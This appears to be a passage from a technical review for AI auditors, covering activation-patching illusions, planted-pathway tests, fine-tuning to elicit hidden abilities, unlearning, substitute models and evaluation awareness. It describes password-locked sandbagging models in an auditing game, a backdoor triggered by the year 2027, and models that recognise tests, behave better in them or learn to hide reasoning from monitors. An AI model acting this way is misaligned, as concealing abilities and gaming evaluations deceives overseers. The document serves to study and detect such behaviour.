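Makelov and colleagues had described a pernicious case two years earlier. Their example network takes a number x, computes the activations (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second activation plus the third. The second activation is always 0, so the output always equals the third, which is x. The first activation has no effect on the output.

Suppose an experimenter patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along a direction made of equal parts of the first two activations, (0.71, 0.71, 0). The formula adds (2, 2, 0) to the state (1, 0, 1), which gives (3, 2, 1), and the network outputs 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction seems to carry x, but the third activation, which actually carries it, is still 1. The first activation differs between the runs but has no effect on the output, and the patch used that difference to turn on the second activation,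 which is normally silent.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-2 small, using the task about Mary and John. They trained DAS to find where the model records the order of the names, searching a block of neurons that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. Patching along the resulting direction cut the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 46.7%, yet copying the whole block's activity raised the lead by 8%.

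To see why, Makelov and colleagues split the direction into the part that the next weights ignore and the remainder. Patching along the remainder alone cut the lead by only 13.5%. They then ran the same test on a direction that DAS had found in the model's running total. Patching along that full direction cut the lead by 140.7%, enough to put the wrong name ahead on average, and patching without the ignored part still cut it by 127.5%. They accept this second direction as the model's own record of the order.

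Blocks of neurons can contain many misleading directions. This block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the running total, so at least three quarters of its independent directions have no effect on what it writes. Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions to exist in most blocks that lie between two communicating parts of a model.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these cases reflect how networks spread information over many activations, and that a good method should find them. Natural inputs cause variation in directions that later layers ignore, so a sound direction may partly overlap with those ignored directions.

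Wu and colleagues support this with the small network. Everyone agrees that its third activation carries x, and patching that activation from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives an output of 5. But after they removed the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output, the patch raised the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the original effect. By that standard, this sound direction is also an illusion.

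The result is 1.8 only if the remainder is left shorter than length 1. Rescaling the remainder to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives 5 again. The misleading direction's remainder also gives 5 after rescaling, because the network has one output and only one direction can affect it. So the test cannot separate the two directions in this network. This supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the test, though not quite for the reason they give. The test did separate the two directions in GPT-2, where the block outputs 768 numbers.

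Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The direction in the block of neurons changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find any structure. They add that a large percentage fall in the right name's lead over the wrong one may mean very little. For example, if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the lead halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of about half is important because models often spread a signal over several components, and three such shifts together would change the answer. Their average starting lead was also large, with the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one.

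The criticism is harder to answer for Makelov and colleagues' second experiment, on factual recall, in which they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained to turn one particular answer into another will naturally do so, and that this is not evidence of how the model stores facts. They want researchers to train directions on many examples and test them on others.

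Both sides accept the arithmetic of the small network. They could not settle how often a successful intervention in a real model relies on a pathway that the model never uses, because nobody knew whether any given intervention relied on one.

### Planting pathways to get a known answer

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), Liu and Chen supplied known answers by adding hidden pathways to four open models: GPT-2 small, two Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights, and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations.

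In one task, the model had to continue "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". In the other, it had to choose "he" or "she" after an opening such as "The king from Paris said that". For each configuration, Liu and Chen added 24 units to a layer after the one they would alter. Each unit computes a weighted sum of that layer's input and subtracts a threshold set just above the highest sum on any test prompt. If the sum never exceeds 4 and the threshold is 4.2, the unit outputs 0 on every prompt. A patch that raises the sum to 5 makes the unit output 0.8, which influences the model's choice of word.

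The pathways did not change the model's answers on the test prompts. After each intervention, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off and checked the answer again. If the intervention had produced the predicted answer but switching off the pathways flipped it, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

The planted pathways were of four kinds. One used new units, another drove an existing neuron beyond its usual activity, and a third spread the extra activity over 64 neurons. The fourth used 128 neurons and kept each one within its natural range, so that only the combination was abnormal.

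#### Distance from natural states

One obvious way to find the wrong-mechanism successes is to measure how far each altered state lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen judged such scores by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Suppose two wrong-mechanism successes score 5 and 2, and two genuine ones score 3 and 1. The wrong-mechanism success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means genuine successes tend to score higher.

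Two common distance measures are the distance to the nearest natural state and the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural states. On the task with "he" and "she", their AUROCs were between 0.21 and 0.46, depending on the model and the kind of pathway. Neither exceeded 0.62 on either task. The wrong-mechanism successes often lay closer to the natural states than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can switch the answer after a small, ordinary-looking change, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

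This is a problem for an auditor who plans to validate a patch by showing that the altered state looks normal. The circle example shows that patches can push the state outside its natural range, but an auditor can't tell which patches mislead by measuring how far outside it they go.

#### A test of later activity

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the intervention. They record the range of activity of each later neuron in ordinary runs that end in the same answer. Then they repeat the intervention while clamping every later neuron to its range, and compute

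H = max(0, L − L′) / M

where L is the chosen answer's lead after the intervention, L′ is its lead with the clamps in place, and M is a typical lead in ordinary runs. If the lead falls from 4 to 1 and a typical lead is 3, H is 1, meaning that abnormal activity supplied as much of the lead as an ordinary run normally has. A departure that later layers ignore gives an H of 0.

For the first three kinds of pathway, the AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 in every model and on both tasks. These scores are high partly because the pathways push single neurons outside their ranges, which is what the test detects. Clamping the new units is also almost the same as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen defined the right answer. They treat these results as a check that the test works at all.

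The fourth kind was the main challenge, and the test did poorly on it, with an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. To let the test also catch abnormal combinations, the researchers tried a second version that first moved later activity onto a surface fitted through similar natural states. This raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in the Pythia models and on Qwen's "is" and "are" task. On the "he" and "she" task, it was 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2, close to guessing. Liu and Chen regard this case as unsolved.

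Individual AUROCs are also unstable. Repeating one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor changed some of them by as much as 0.21, so the averages over many configurations are more reliable than any single value.

#### What DAS found when a shortcut existed

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models with planted pathways. On the "he" and "she" task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on the first three kinds of pathway. On the other task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but between 47% and 76% in Qwen.

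When the researchers barred DAS from the directions that carried most of the genuine signal, it still changed between 12% and 26% of GPT-2's "he" and "she" answers. Every success relied mainly on a planted pathway of one of the first three kinds. An experimenter who didn't know which pathways were planted might have reported that the model stores grammatical gender in a second place.

In the unrestricted search on GPT-2, penalising abnormal later activity during training cut the share of successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, though the success rate also fell slightly. But when DAS could not use the genuine directions, at least 92% of its remaining successes still relied on planted pathways. Liu and Chen did not try the penalty on the larger models.

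### How often this happens in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often such pathways occur in unmodified models. Liu and Chen therefore ran their clamping test on the unmodified versions of the same four models and counted the successful interventions with H above 1.

Almost no successes depended on abnormal activity in this sense. For patching whole activation lists, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, the share was at most 0.8% in every model and task. When DAS was restricted in the larger Pythia model, with a single main component and the best ordinary direction off limits, none of its 2,232 successes depended on such activity. Liu and Chen think the genuine signal probably extends beyond a few directions, which fits Wu and colleagues' account.

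Qwen was the exception. When the researchers restricted DAS in the same way at the final token, H was above 1 in 49 of its 154 successes (about 32%) on the "is" and "are" task. When they barred four components instead of one, H was above 1 in 47 of 155 successes (about 30%). The altered states were also much further from natural states than the ones ordinary patches produced at the same place. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism and self-repair after the clamping could distort H.

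The low figures elsewhere are reassuring only about pathways that the test can detect. When Liu and Chen applied the same cut-off to the models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes for the first three kinds, but at most 2.6% for the kind that keeps every neuron within its range. The test also examines only neurons at the final token, so it could miss a pathway through attention heads or earlier tokens. An auditor who copies whole activation lists in a model of this size has fair evidence that the answer doesn't depend on single neurons behaving abnormally. A direction found by a search program needs more support, especially if the obvious directions were excluded first.

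### Checks to report with an intervention

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) is a useful example of supporting a claim with several checks. The researchers gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and an answer it had produced earlier, and asked it to choose one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence only when it has to state it, or has already done so by the end of the answer.

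In one experiment they replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which reduced the stated confidence to the lowest rating. They then restored the normal activations at one token in one layer and measured

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (normal − corrupted)

For instance, if confidence is normally 0.9, falls to 0.1 and returns to 0.3, the recovery is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. Restoring the activity at the line break right after the answer, at layer 25, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. Restoring it at the next token recovered −1.4%, effectively nothing. Comparing neighbouring positions in this way shows that the recovery depends on where the activity is restored.

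The researchers also copied the activations at the line break from one question to another. The two questions differ in subject as well as in confidence, so activations from a different subject might disturb the rating by themselves. To check for this, the researchers compared swaps between a confident and an unconfident case with swaps between two cases of similar confidence, using the same recipients and matching question and answer lengths. Swaps between cases that differed in confidence moved the rating towards the donor's confidence, and by more than swaps between similar cases disturbed it.

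Next, they checked whether their interventions had pushed the model's states outside their natural range. For each altered state, they reported its cosine similarity to the original, which is 1 when the two states point in the same direction, and the ratio of the two states' lengths. They compared both with natural variation at the same token across 3,000 cases. In the restoration experiment, the corrupted and normal states at the line break had a similarity of 0.999 and a length ratio of 0.94. The middle 90% of natural pairs had similarities from 0.998 to 0.999 and length ratios from 0.90 to 1.10, so this change was within the usual variation.

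Kumaran and colleagues' figures do not quite support their conclusion that all their interventions stayed within natural variation. They also used steering, which adds a fixed direction to the activations, here to raise or lower confidence. At the higher of the two strengths in their table, the similarity was between 0.992 and 0.995, below the natural lower limit of 0.997 or 0.998. At the lower strength, it stayed within the limits. The table gives no figures for the swaps. An auditor should report this comparison separately for every intervention and strength, so that readers can discount those that fall outside natural variation.

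Passing the distance check is still weak evidence about mechanism, because distance did badly in Liu and Chen's experiments. The comparison with the next token is stronger evidence against general disruption, since similar departures there had no effect on confidence. But both checks would miss a hidden pathway that responds only to activity at the line break. An auditor can look for one by clamping later neurons to their ordinary ranges, then report how much of the effect remains and what kinds of pathway this test would miss.

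If a program searched for the direction, the report should also give the direction's accuracy on examples the search did not use, and the effect of patching the whole component. A direction is suspect if patching it works much better than patching the whole component, as with the block of neurons in Makelov and colleagues' study.

Kumaran and colleagues repeated their experiments with other prompts, datasets and models. In Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, restoring the activations at the line break again recovered confidence, but replacing them with an average had no more effect than replacing those at the next token. The information was also present in the written reasoning, especially near its end, so the model could probably get it from there.

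## Retraining the model or studying a simplified substitute

Unlike patching, fine-tuning a model or studying a substitute means the auditor examines a different network from the one people use. The auditor then needs a reason to think the findings also apply to the network people use.

### Fine-tuning a copy to bring out an ability

Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking exercises. It may be bad at hacking, or it may have an ability that it does not show in tests. To find out, an auditor can fine-tune a copy of the model on a few correct solutions and test the copy on other exercises. If the copy solves 60% of them, it can certainly hack, but the auditor still does not know whether the original could. The training may have removed whatever suppressed the original's ability, or it may have taught the copy to hack.

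The amount of training can help an auditor judge whether retraining taught the model an ability or revealed one it already had. One worked solution contains little that would help with a different exercise, so a large gain from training on it suggests that the model already had the ability. If the model had trained on 100,000 solutions, the auditor could not tell whether the ability was new.

For better evidence, the auditor can give the same training to a control model known to lack the ability. If the control's score rises from 20% to 30%, the training alone accounts for about 10 points of the first model's 40-point gain, leaving 30 to explain. The two models should be alike in other respects, because a large model may learn more than a small one from the same example.

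The control also corrects for a bias in how auditors choose which score to report. They often test the copy at several points during training and keep the best score. If chance gives each score a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten equally good versions will score nearly 8 points too high on average. If the auditor trains and scores the control in the same way, its score will be too high by the same amount.

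An auditor can test whether fine-tuning taught a model new facts or brought out facts it already knew, using only that model. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a method from a paper by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger. The auditor collects facts that are independent of each other, fine-tunes the model on some of them and tests it on the rest. Since the remaining facts can't be inferred from the ones in the training set, a large gain on them must come from knowledge the weights already held.

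### An auditing game with models that underperform

A model is sandbagging when it conceals its abilities during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute ran to find out which methods detect sandbagging.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. It trained two of the models to sandbag, or underperform, unless the input contained a password. These were planted-flaw models, which researchers train to have a known hidden fault so that they can score audit methods. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 points higher with the password on at least one test, which showed that it had the ability it was hiding. The other three models were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to arouse suspicion.

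A blue team of the same size received the weights and the test results, but no information about how the models were trained. It could compare each model with a small Llama model of 8 billion weights that it knew to be harmless. It had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then 80 more in which it could also fine-tune them.

| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's credence in sandbagging, before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
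|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A 70-billion-weight Llama that imitates the small Llama on most tests unless it sees a password | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | The same Llama, underperforming only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | A harmless model that overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | A harmless model that sometimes changes language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | A harmless model, the small Llama with extra layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

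The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Its credences that models were sandbagging are probably exaggerated, because winning required at least 90% for every sandbagging model and at most 50% for every harmless one.

After the first phase, the blue team was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar had sandbagged on most of the tests. The red team had trained it to match the small Llama's next-token probabilities, so its errors looked like those of a weaker model, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. Yew was the blue team's own trusted model in disguise. Because the team expected more from a model of that apparent size, it mistook Yew's ordinary failures for deliberate ones.

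Trying different prompts was no better, because some prompts unrelated to the task raised the scores of harmless models as much as those of sandbagging ones. Linear probes for deception did best in this phase. They gave high readings on Cedar across many tests, but double negatives also produced high readings in Baobab and Oak, and the blue team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

In the second phase, the blue team repeatedly fine-tuned the model on one transcript of Claude Opus 4 solving a problem that the model found hard. This raised Cedar's scores above the level that the password unlocks. The team ran out of time to try the method on hacking exercises. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

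Oak's password raises the same score by only 13 points, so the planted fault accounts for only that much of the gain. The other 22 points or so came from something else. The transcript may have taught Oak how to approach such exercises, or brought out ability that the undamaged model does not normally show either. An auditor who attributed the whole gain to concealed ability would have overestimated that ability almost threefold.

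Harmless models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it, and the trusted Llama gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. A gain of that size can therefore occur without sandbagging. On noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after training on one game. Their opponent always played the same way, so training on that game taught them every move they needed to win.

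Other ways of changing the weights were less useful. Training Cedar on one test often brought out its ability on others, but this failed with Oak, which sandbagged on only one test. Training the models to stop refusing requests produced no gains. The researchers also added random noise to the weights, hoping to break whatever suppressed the ability. On average, the best score at any noise level was 9% above the normal score when a model was sandbagging and 4% above it when it was not, but individual results varied too much for an auditor to tell the two cases apart.

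Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. They advise developers to train a model on the task before measuring what it can do. That is enough for an auditor who has to report the most a model could do, but not enough to tell whether the original model concealed the ability or merely failed to use it.

The game involved one blue team and few models, and a password lock may be easier to undo than underperformance that arises on its own. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model might perform well whenever it detects training but still underperform elsewhere. Fine-tuning would then leave the fault in place, and the auditor would see no sign of it on the training tasks.

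### Unlearning that leaves the knowledge in place

An auditor who needs a control model that lacks some ability might try to make one by unlearning, which is further training meant to delete knowledge. Developers also use unlearning to make models safer. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested published models that had supposedly unlearned how to carry out cyberattacks, and found that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

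The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* that the researchers used 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. When asked to choose A, B, C or D, some models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The researchers then left out the letters and compared the probability each model gave to the full text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

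Looking inside the models showed that unlearning had lowered the scores in two ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity acted like a backdoor trigger and disrupted the internal computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked this way. In other models, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers and then disappear near the output. Neurons that are active on all text had become 3 to 50 times as active, and several hundred times as active with one method.

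Interventions confirmed that much of the knowledge was still there. In several models with about 460,000 neurons each, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier activity put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. For two other methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing one direction is unlikely to teach a model hundreds of facts about computer security, so this is strong evidence that the facts were already in the weights.

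Fine-tuning experiments had already given reason to doubt that unlearning removes facts from a model. 新智元 reports that Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the supposedly deleted facts in 2024, and accuracy on the others returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

The nine models that failed the ranking test may have lost the knowledge, or may still hold it in a form the test does not detect. An auditor can learn more by measuring how much training brings it back. Anthropic's *selective gradient masking* (2025) describes a method that confines dangerous knowledge to certain weights during training, so that developers can delete those weights afterwards. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as much retraining as after traditional unlearning. The natural standard for complete removal is a model that never saw the material. If the audited model regains the knowledge faster than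 such a model acquires it, some of it was probably still there.

### Running a model on a sparse autoencoder's output

A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a few nameable features, can also form part of a substitute model. During a run, the experimenter replaces a layer's activations h with the autoencoder's reconstruction ĥ, so the later layers receive only what the features captured.

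A small reconstruction error can change how a model behaves. Suppose h is (5, 4) and the autoencoder rebuilds it as (4.88, 3.84), an error of about 3% of h's length. A later neuron multiplies the second number by 10, subtracts 39 and replaces negative totals with zero. In the original model, it outputs 40 − 39 = 1. In the substitute, the total is 38.4 − 39 = −0.6, so it outputs 0. If that neuron controls a refusal, the two models behave differently.

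Researchers often report reconstruction error. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) replaced both the blocks of neurons and the attention layers of a chess network with sparse versions. Each version's average error was less than 0.3 of the average length of the true output. Each explained more than 60% of the variance, so up to 40% of the variance in a layer could be missing. These figures do not measure how much worse the network would play with the sparse versions in place, so an auditor should also ask for a comparison of the network's outputs with and without them.

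### The substitute models used in circuit tracing

Circuit tracing maps which features influenced which others on the way to an output. It usually relies on transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate a block of neurons. A transcoder takes the block's input and predicts its output from a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads one layer can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later block. Replacing all the blocks with transcoders gives a substitute for the whole model, though it keeps the original attention heads.

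How closely the substitute matches the original model depends on how much information it takes from that model. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) reports that a model running entirely on cross-layer transcoder output has the same top prediction as the original on only about 50% of prompts from a large, varied text collection.

For a single prompt, researchers can make the substitute's output match the original's exactly. They run the original first, save its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the factors that rescale its activations, and make the substitute use both. At each layer they then add an error term, which is the original block's output minus the transcoder's. If the true output is 10 and the features supply 7, the error term is 3. If the features supplied only 1, the error term would be 9 and the match would still be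 exact, so an exact match isn't evidence that the features are right. The error terms are also unexplained, so an auditor should check how much of the influence on the output passes through them. And because the attention patterns come from the original, the map cannot show why the model attended to one token rather than another.

Agreement between a substitute and the original model can be much higher on a narrow set of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a substitute for a model with 0.6 billion weights agreed with it on 98.7% of tokens, measured on 50 prompts for each stage of the task studied. An agreement rate therefore applies only to the kind of text it was measured on.

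Substitutes for image models have similar limits. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested versions of CLIP, which processes an image as a set of patches plus one summary token. When the experimenters replaced activity only at the summary token, accuracy on one set of photographs stayed between 61.3% and 61.7%, compared with 61.65% for the original. Replacing it at every token and layer clearly lowered accuracy, because errors in the early layers built up. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 blocks of neurons in a model that generates pictures. The pictures kept their composition and style, but their textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. An auditor checking the model's pictures for hidden marks would be examining the details that the substitute reproduces least accurately.

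#### Whether the substitute works in the same way

A substitute that produces the right output may still compute it differently. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 published transcoders and found that many of their features are close copies of single neurons in the original network. In late layers, these copies typically account for about half or more of all feature activity.

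The remaining features are harder to trace to the original model. Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained transcoders from different random starting values and looked for features that reappeared. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in another run, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. In one with a million features, only about 22,000 had a match. They also compared how the output of each layer shifts when its input changes slightly. The copied neurons mostly behaved like the original layer, while the other features matched it less well. An auditor who bases a finding on a transcoder feature should therefore check whether it reappears after retraining.

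Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a substitute from the original model's neurons. They kept only the most active ones and trained a simple correction to their combined output. This substitute reconstructed the activations less accurately than transcoders did, but its predictions were closer to the original model's. Some of what a transcoder learns in order to reconstruct activations seems to have no effect on the model's behaviour.

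This supports Cammarata's complaint that researchers study a trained approximation and usually ignore the network itself. Arora and colleagues built a system that traces circuits through a model's own neurons. But transcoders are better than neurons at picking out narrow concepts. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature actually responded to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron in an ordinary model almost never did.

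### Models trained to have few connections

Another approach is to train a readable model from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code at OpenAI. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few enough connections for a person to follow.

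The researchers set 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its error low. The circuit that remained was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent circuit in an ordinary model with a similar overall prediction error. The circuit for quotation marks had only nine connections. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the network in place sharply reduced performance on its task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can interpret a substantial share of the surviving weights individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

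For a model of a given size, fewer connections mean worse predictions. Making the model larger reduces this loss of ability, but nobody had found a way to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues call the models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they will probably never match the leading systems.

These models don't imitate any particular original. Two models with the same average error can make different mistakes, so a circuit in one is only a hypothesis about another. The researchers tested one such hypothesis. To close a list, their model averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would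 close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) counts people as understanding a network's decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. The bracket experiment meets this standard for one behaviour. It does not prove that the ordinary models use the same averaging, since other mechanisms might also fail on long lists.

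To study a particular model through a simplified substitute, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that convert each model's activations into the other's at every layer. The training aims for runs that switch between the two models to still give the original's predictions. The substitute is therefore trained to match the original's intermediate steps as well as its answers, but the results are preliminary.

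### What agreement on 90% of inputs supports

Suppose a substitute gives the same answer as the original on 90% of a fair sample of inputs. The only inputs on which one of them can misbehave without the other are those where their answers differ, so

|r − s| ≤ d

where r is the share of inputs on which the original misbehaves, s is the share on which the substitute does, and d is the share on which they disagree. With d at 10%, a substitute that misbehaves on 15% of inputs shows that the original misbehaves on at least 5%. If the substitute never misbehaves, the original may still do so on up to 10% of inputs. Agreement of this kind can therefore support a claim that a common fault exists, but not a claim that a rare one is absent.

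Agreement falls quickly as answers get longer. If two models agree on each token 90% of the time, and the disagreements are independent, they produce the same 20 tokens with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. At 50% per token, the probability is about one in a million.

A 90% agreement rate can also be less impressive than it sounds, because much ordinary text is easy to predict. Almost any competent language model will continue "once upon a" with "time". An auditor should measure how often an unrelated model of similar ability agrees with the original on the same text. If that model agrees on 85% of tokens, the substitute's 90% is weak evidence that it works the way the original does.

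The remaining 10% is unlikely to be a random sample of the original's behaviour. Training reduces a substitute's average error on a large body of text, and a pattern that occurs once in a million tokens contributes very little to that average. A substitute with a limited number of active features can omit such a pattern with almost no increase in error. But an auditor searching for a backdoor is looking for rare patterns. One of the models that 新智元 describes had a hidden tendency to talk about Israeli food, but only if the year was 2027. The prompts in the audit never mentioned that year, so the behaviour did not appear. A substitute built from similar prompts could match the model's output on every one of them and still lack the behaviour.

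The auditor can first look at the inputs on which the substitute and the original disagree, and report what those inputs have in common. If many of them concern weapons or mention a particular date, the substitute is a poor guide to how the original handles such inputs. A mechanism found in the substitute remains a hypothesis about the original until ablating or patching the original has the effect predicted from the substitute.

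## When being examined changes how the model behaves

A model may respond differently to a test prompt than it would to an ordinary user, because the prompt can contain signs of a test, such as a simulated tool whose replies contradict each other. This can happen even if the auditor doesn't fine-tune the model, which would change its weights, or patch it, which would change its activations during a run.

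IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that tie release and safeguard decisions to risk thresholds, and that test results inform those thresholds. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, the results will make it look safer than it is.

Examining a model can also change it more slowly, through training. If a developer penalises whatever auditors find in a model's reasoning, the model may learn to reveal less there while misbehaving as much as before.

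### Evaluation awareness in written reasoning

The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. Researchers usually have another language model, called a grader, mark each transcript, because there are too many for people to read.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that, in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of runs. This figure does not show how often the model concluded that it was in a test, or whether it then acted differently. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

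A day later, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise acknowledged that the company's newer models can often recognise a test and may then give the answers evaluators expect. OpenAI therefore also monitors models during training and in use, and has auditors search for misbehaviour.

Earlier in the year, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, had traced where this kind of reasoning comes from. It followed o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, through the part of its training that aimed only to make it more capable. This training included no alignment tests, but o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test in 2% of such tests at the start and 20.6% by the end. The share stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability.

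The researchers also counted a broader category, "metagaming", which covers any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. It became more common in both alignment and ability tests. In one environment, the model was told in the prompt that it was in an evaluation and that scoring too high would block its release. Its reasoning about the evaluation increased over training. This reasoning did not increase when the model was told that scoring too low would block release. Awareness measured on one prompt may therefore not predict awareness on another well, even when both prompts mention an evaluation.

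Such counts also depend on whether the grader recognises the model's vocabulary. As training went on, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for graders and overseers. It used "Redwood", the name of a research organisation, for almost anything to do with AI safety. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read extensively by hand to find these terms. A grader that looked only for "test" or "evaluation" would have missed them.

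They found much less metagaming in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with OpenAI's internal coding agents, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The samples came from different models, so the two rates are not comparable.

### Evaluation awareness in activations

A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 using their natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in prose. They picked 50 tokens at random from the model's replies in each transcript, generated a description for each, and had a grader mark any description that referred to a test. They counted the model as aware in a transcript if the grader marked at least one description.

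One test gave the model the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. In one transcript, the model did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion that the scenario was constructed. But a description of its activations read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often its tool found signs that the model was aware of being tested. The rate was 16% in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while programming, such as deleting important files, though the model never mentioned a test. It was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations whose users had agreed to let Anthropic train on them.

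Because a single hit marks a whole transcript as aware, even a low rate of false alarms could mislabel many transcripts. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. If the other 3% were all false alarms, and false alarms were equally likely on any description, a transcript with 50 descriptions would have about a 78% chance (1 − 0.97^50) of containing at least one. The low rate in real conversations is therefore better evidence that false alarms are rare than the agreement figure is. Fewer than 1% of those transcripts were marked, so the grader can have raised false alarms on no more than about one description in 5,000.

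That rate might still be higher on text that resembles a test. The tool marked two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own programmers, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed the inputs in ways that should make a test easier or harder to recognise. When they made test prompts more realistic, for example, the measured awareness fell. The measure responds to something related to recognising tests, but nobody can check it against what the model recognised.

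The 26% on SWE-bench Verified may reflect only that the model recognised well-known programming problems, since some descriptions named the benchmark. That is different from suspecting that someone is checking for misconduct.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a stricter definition. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains that an investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript and a judge scored the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected awareness of a test to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. Comparing the 43% with AISI's 96% would not show how much awareness goes unspoken, because the figures come from different tests and AISI counted any run in which the possibility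 of a test came up.

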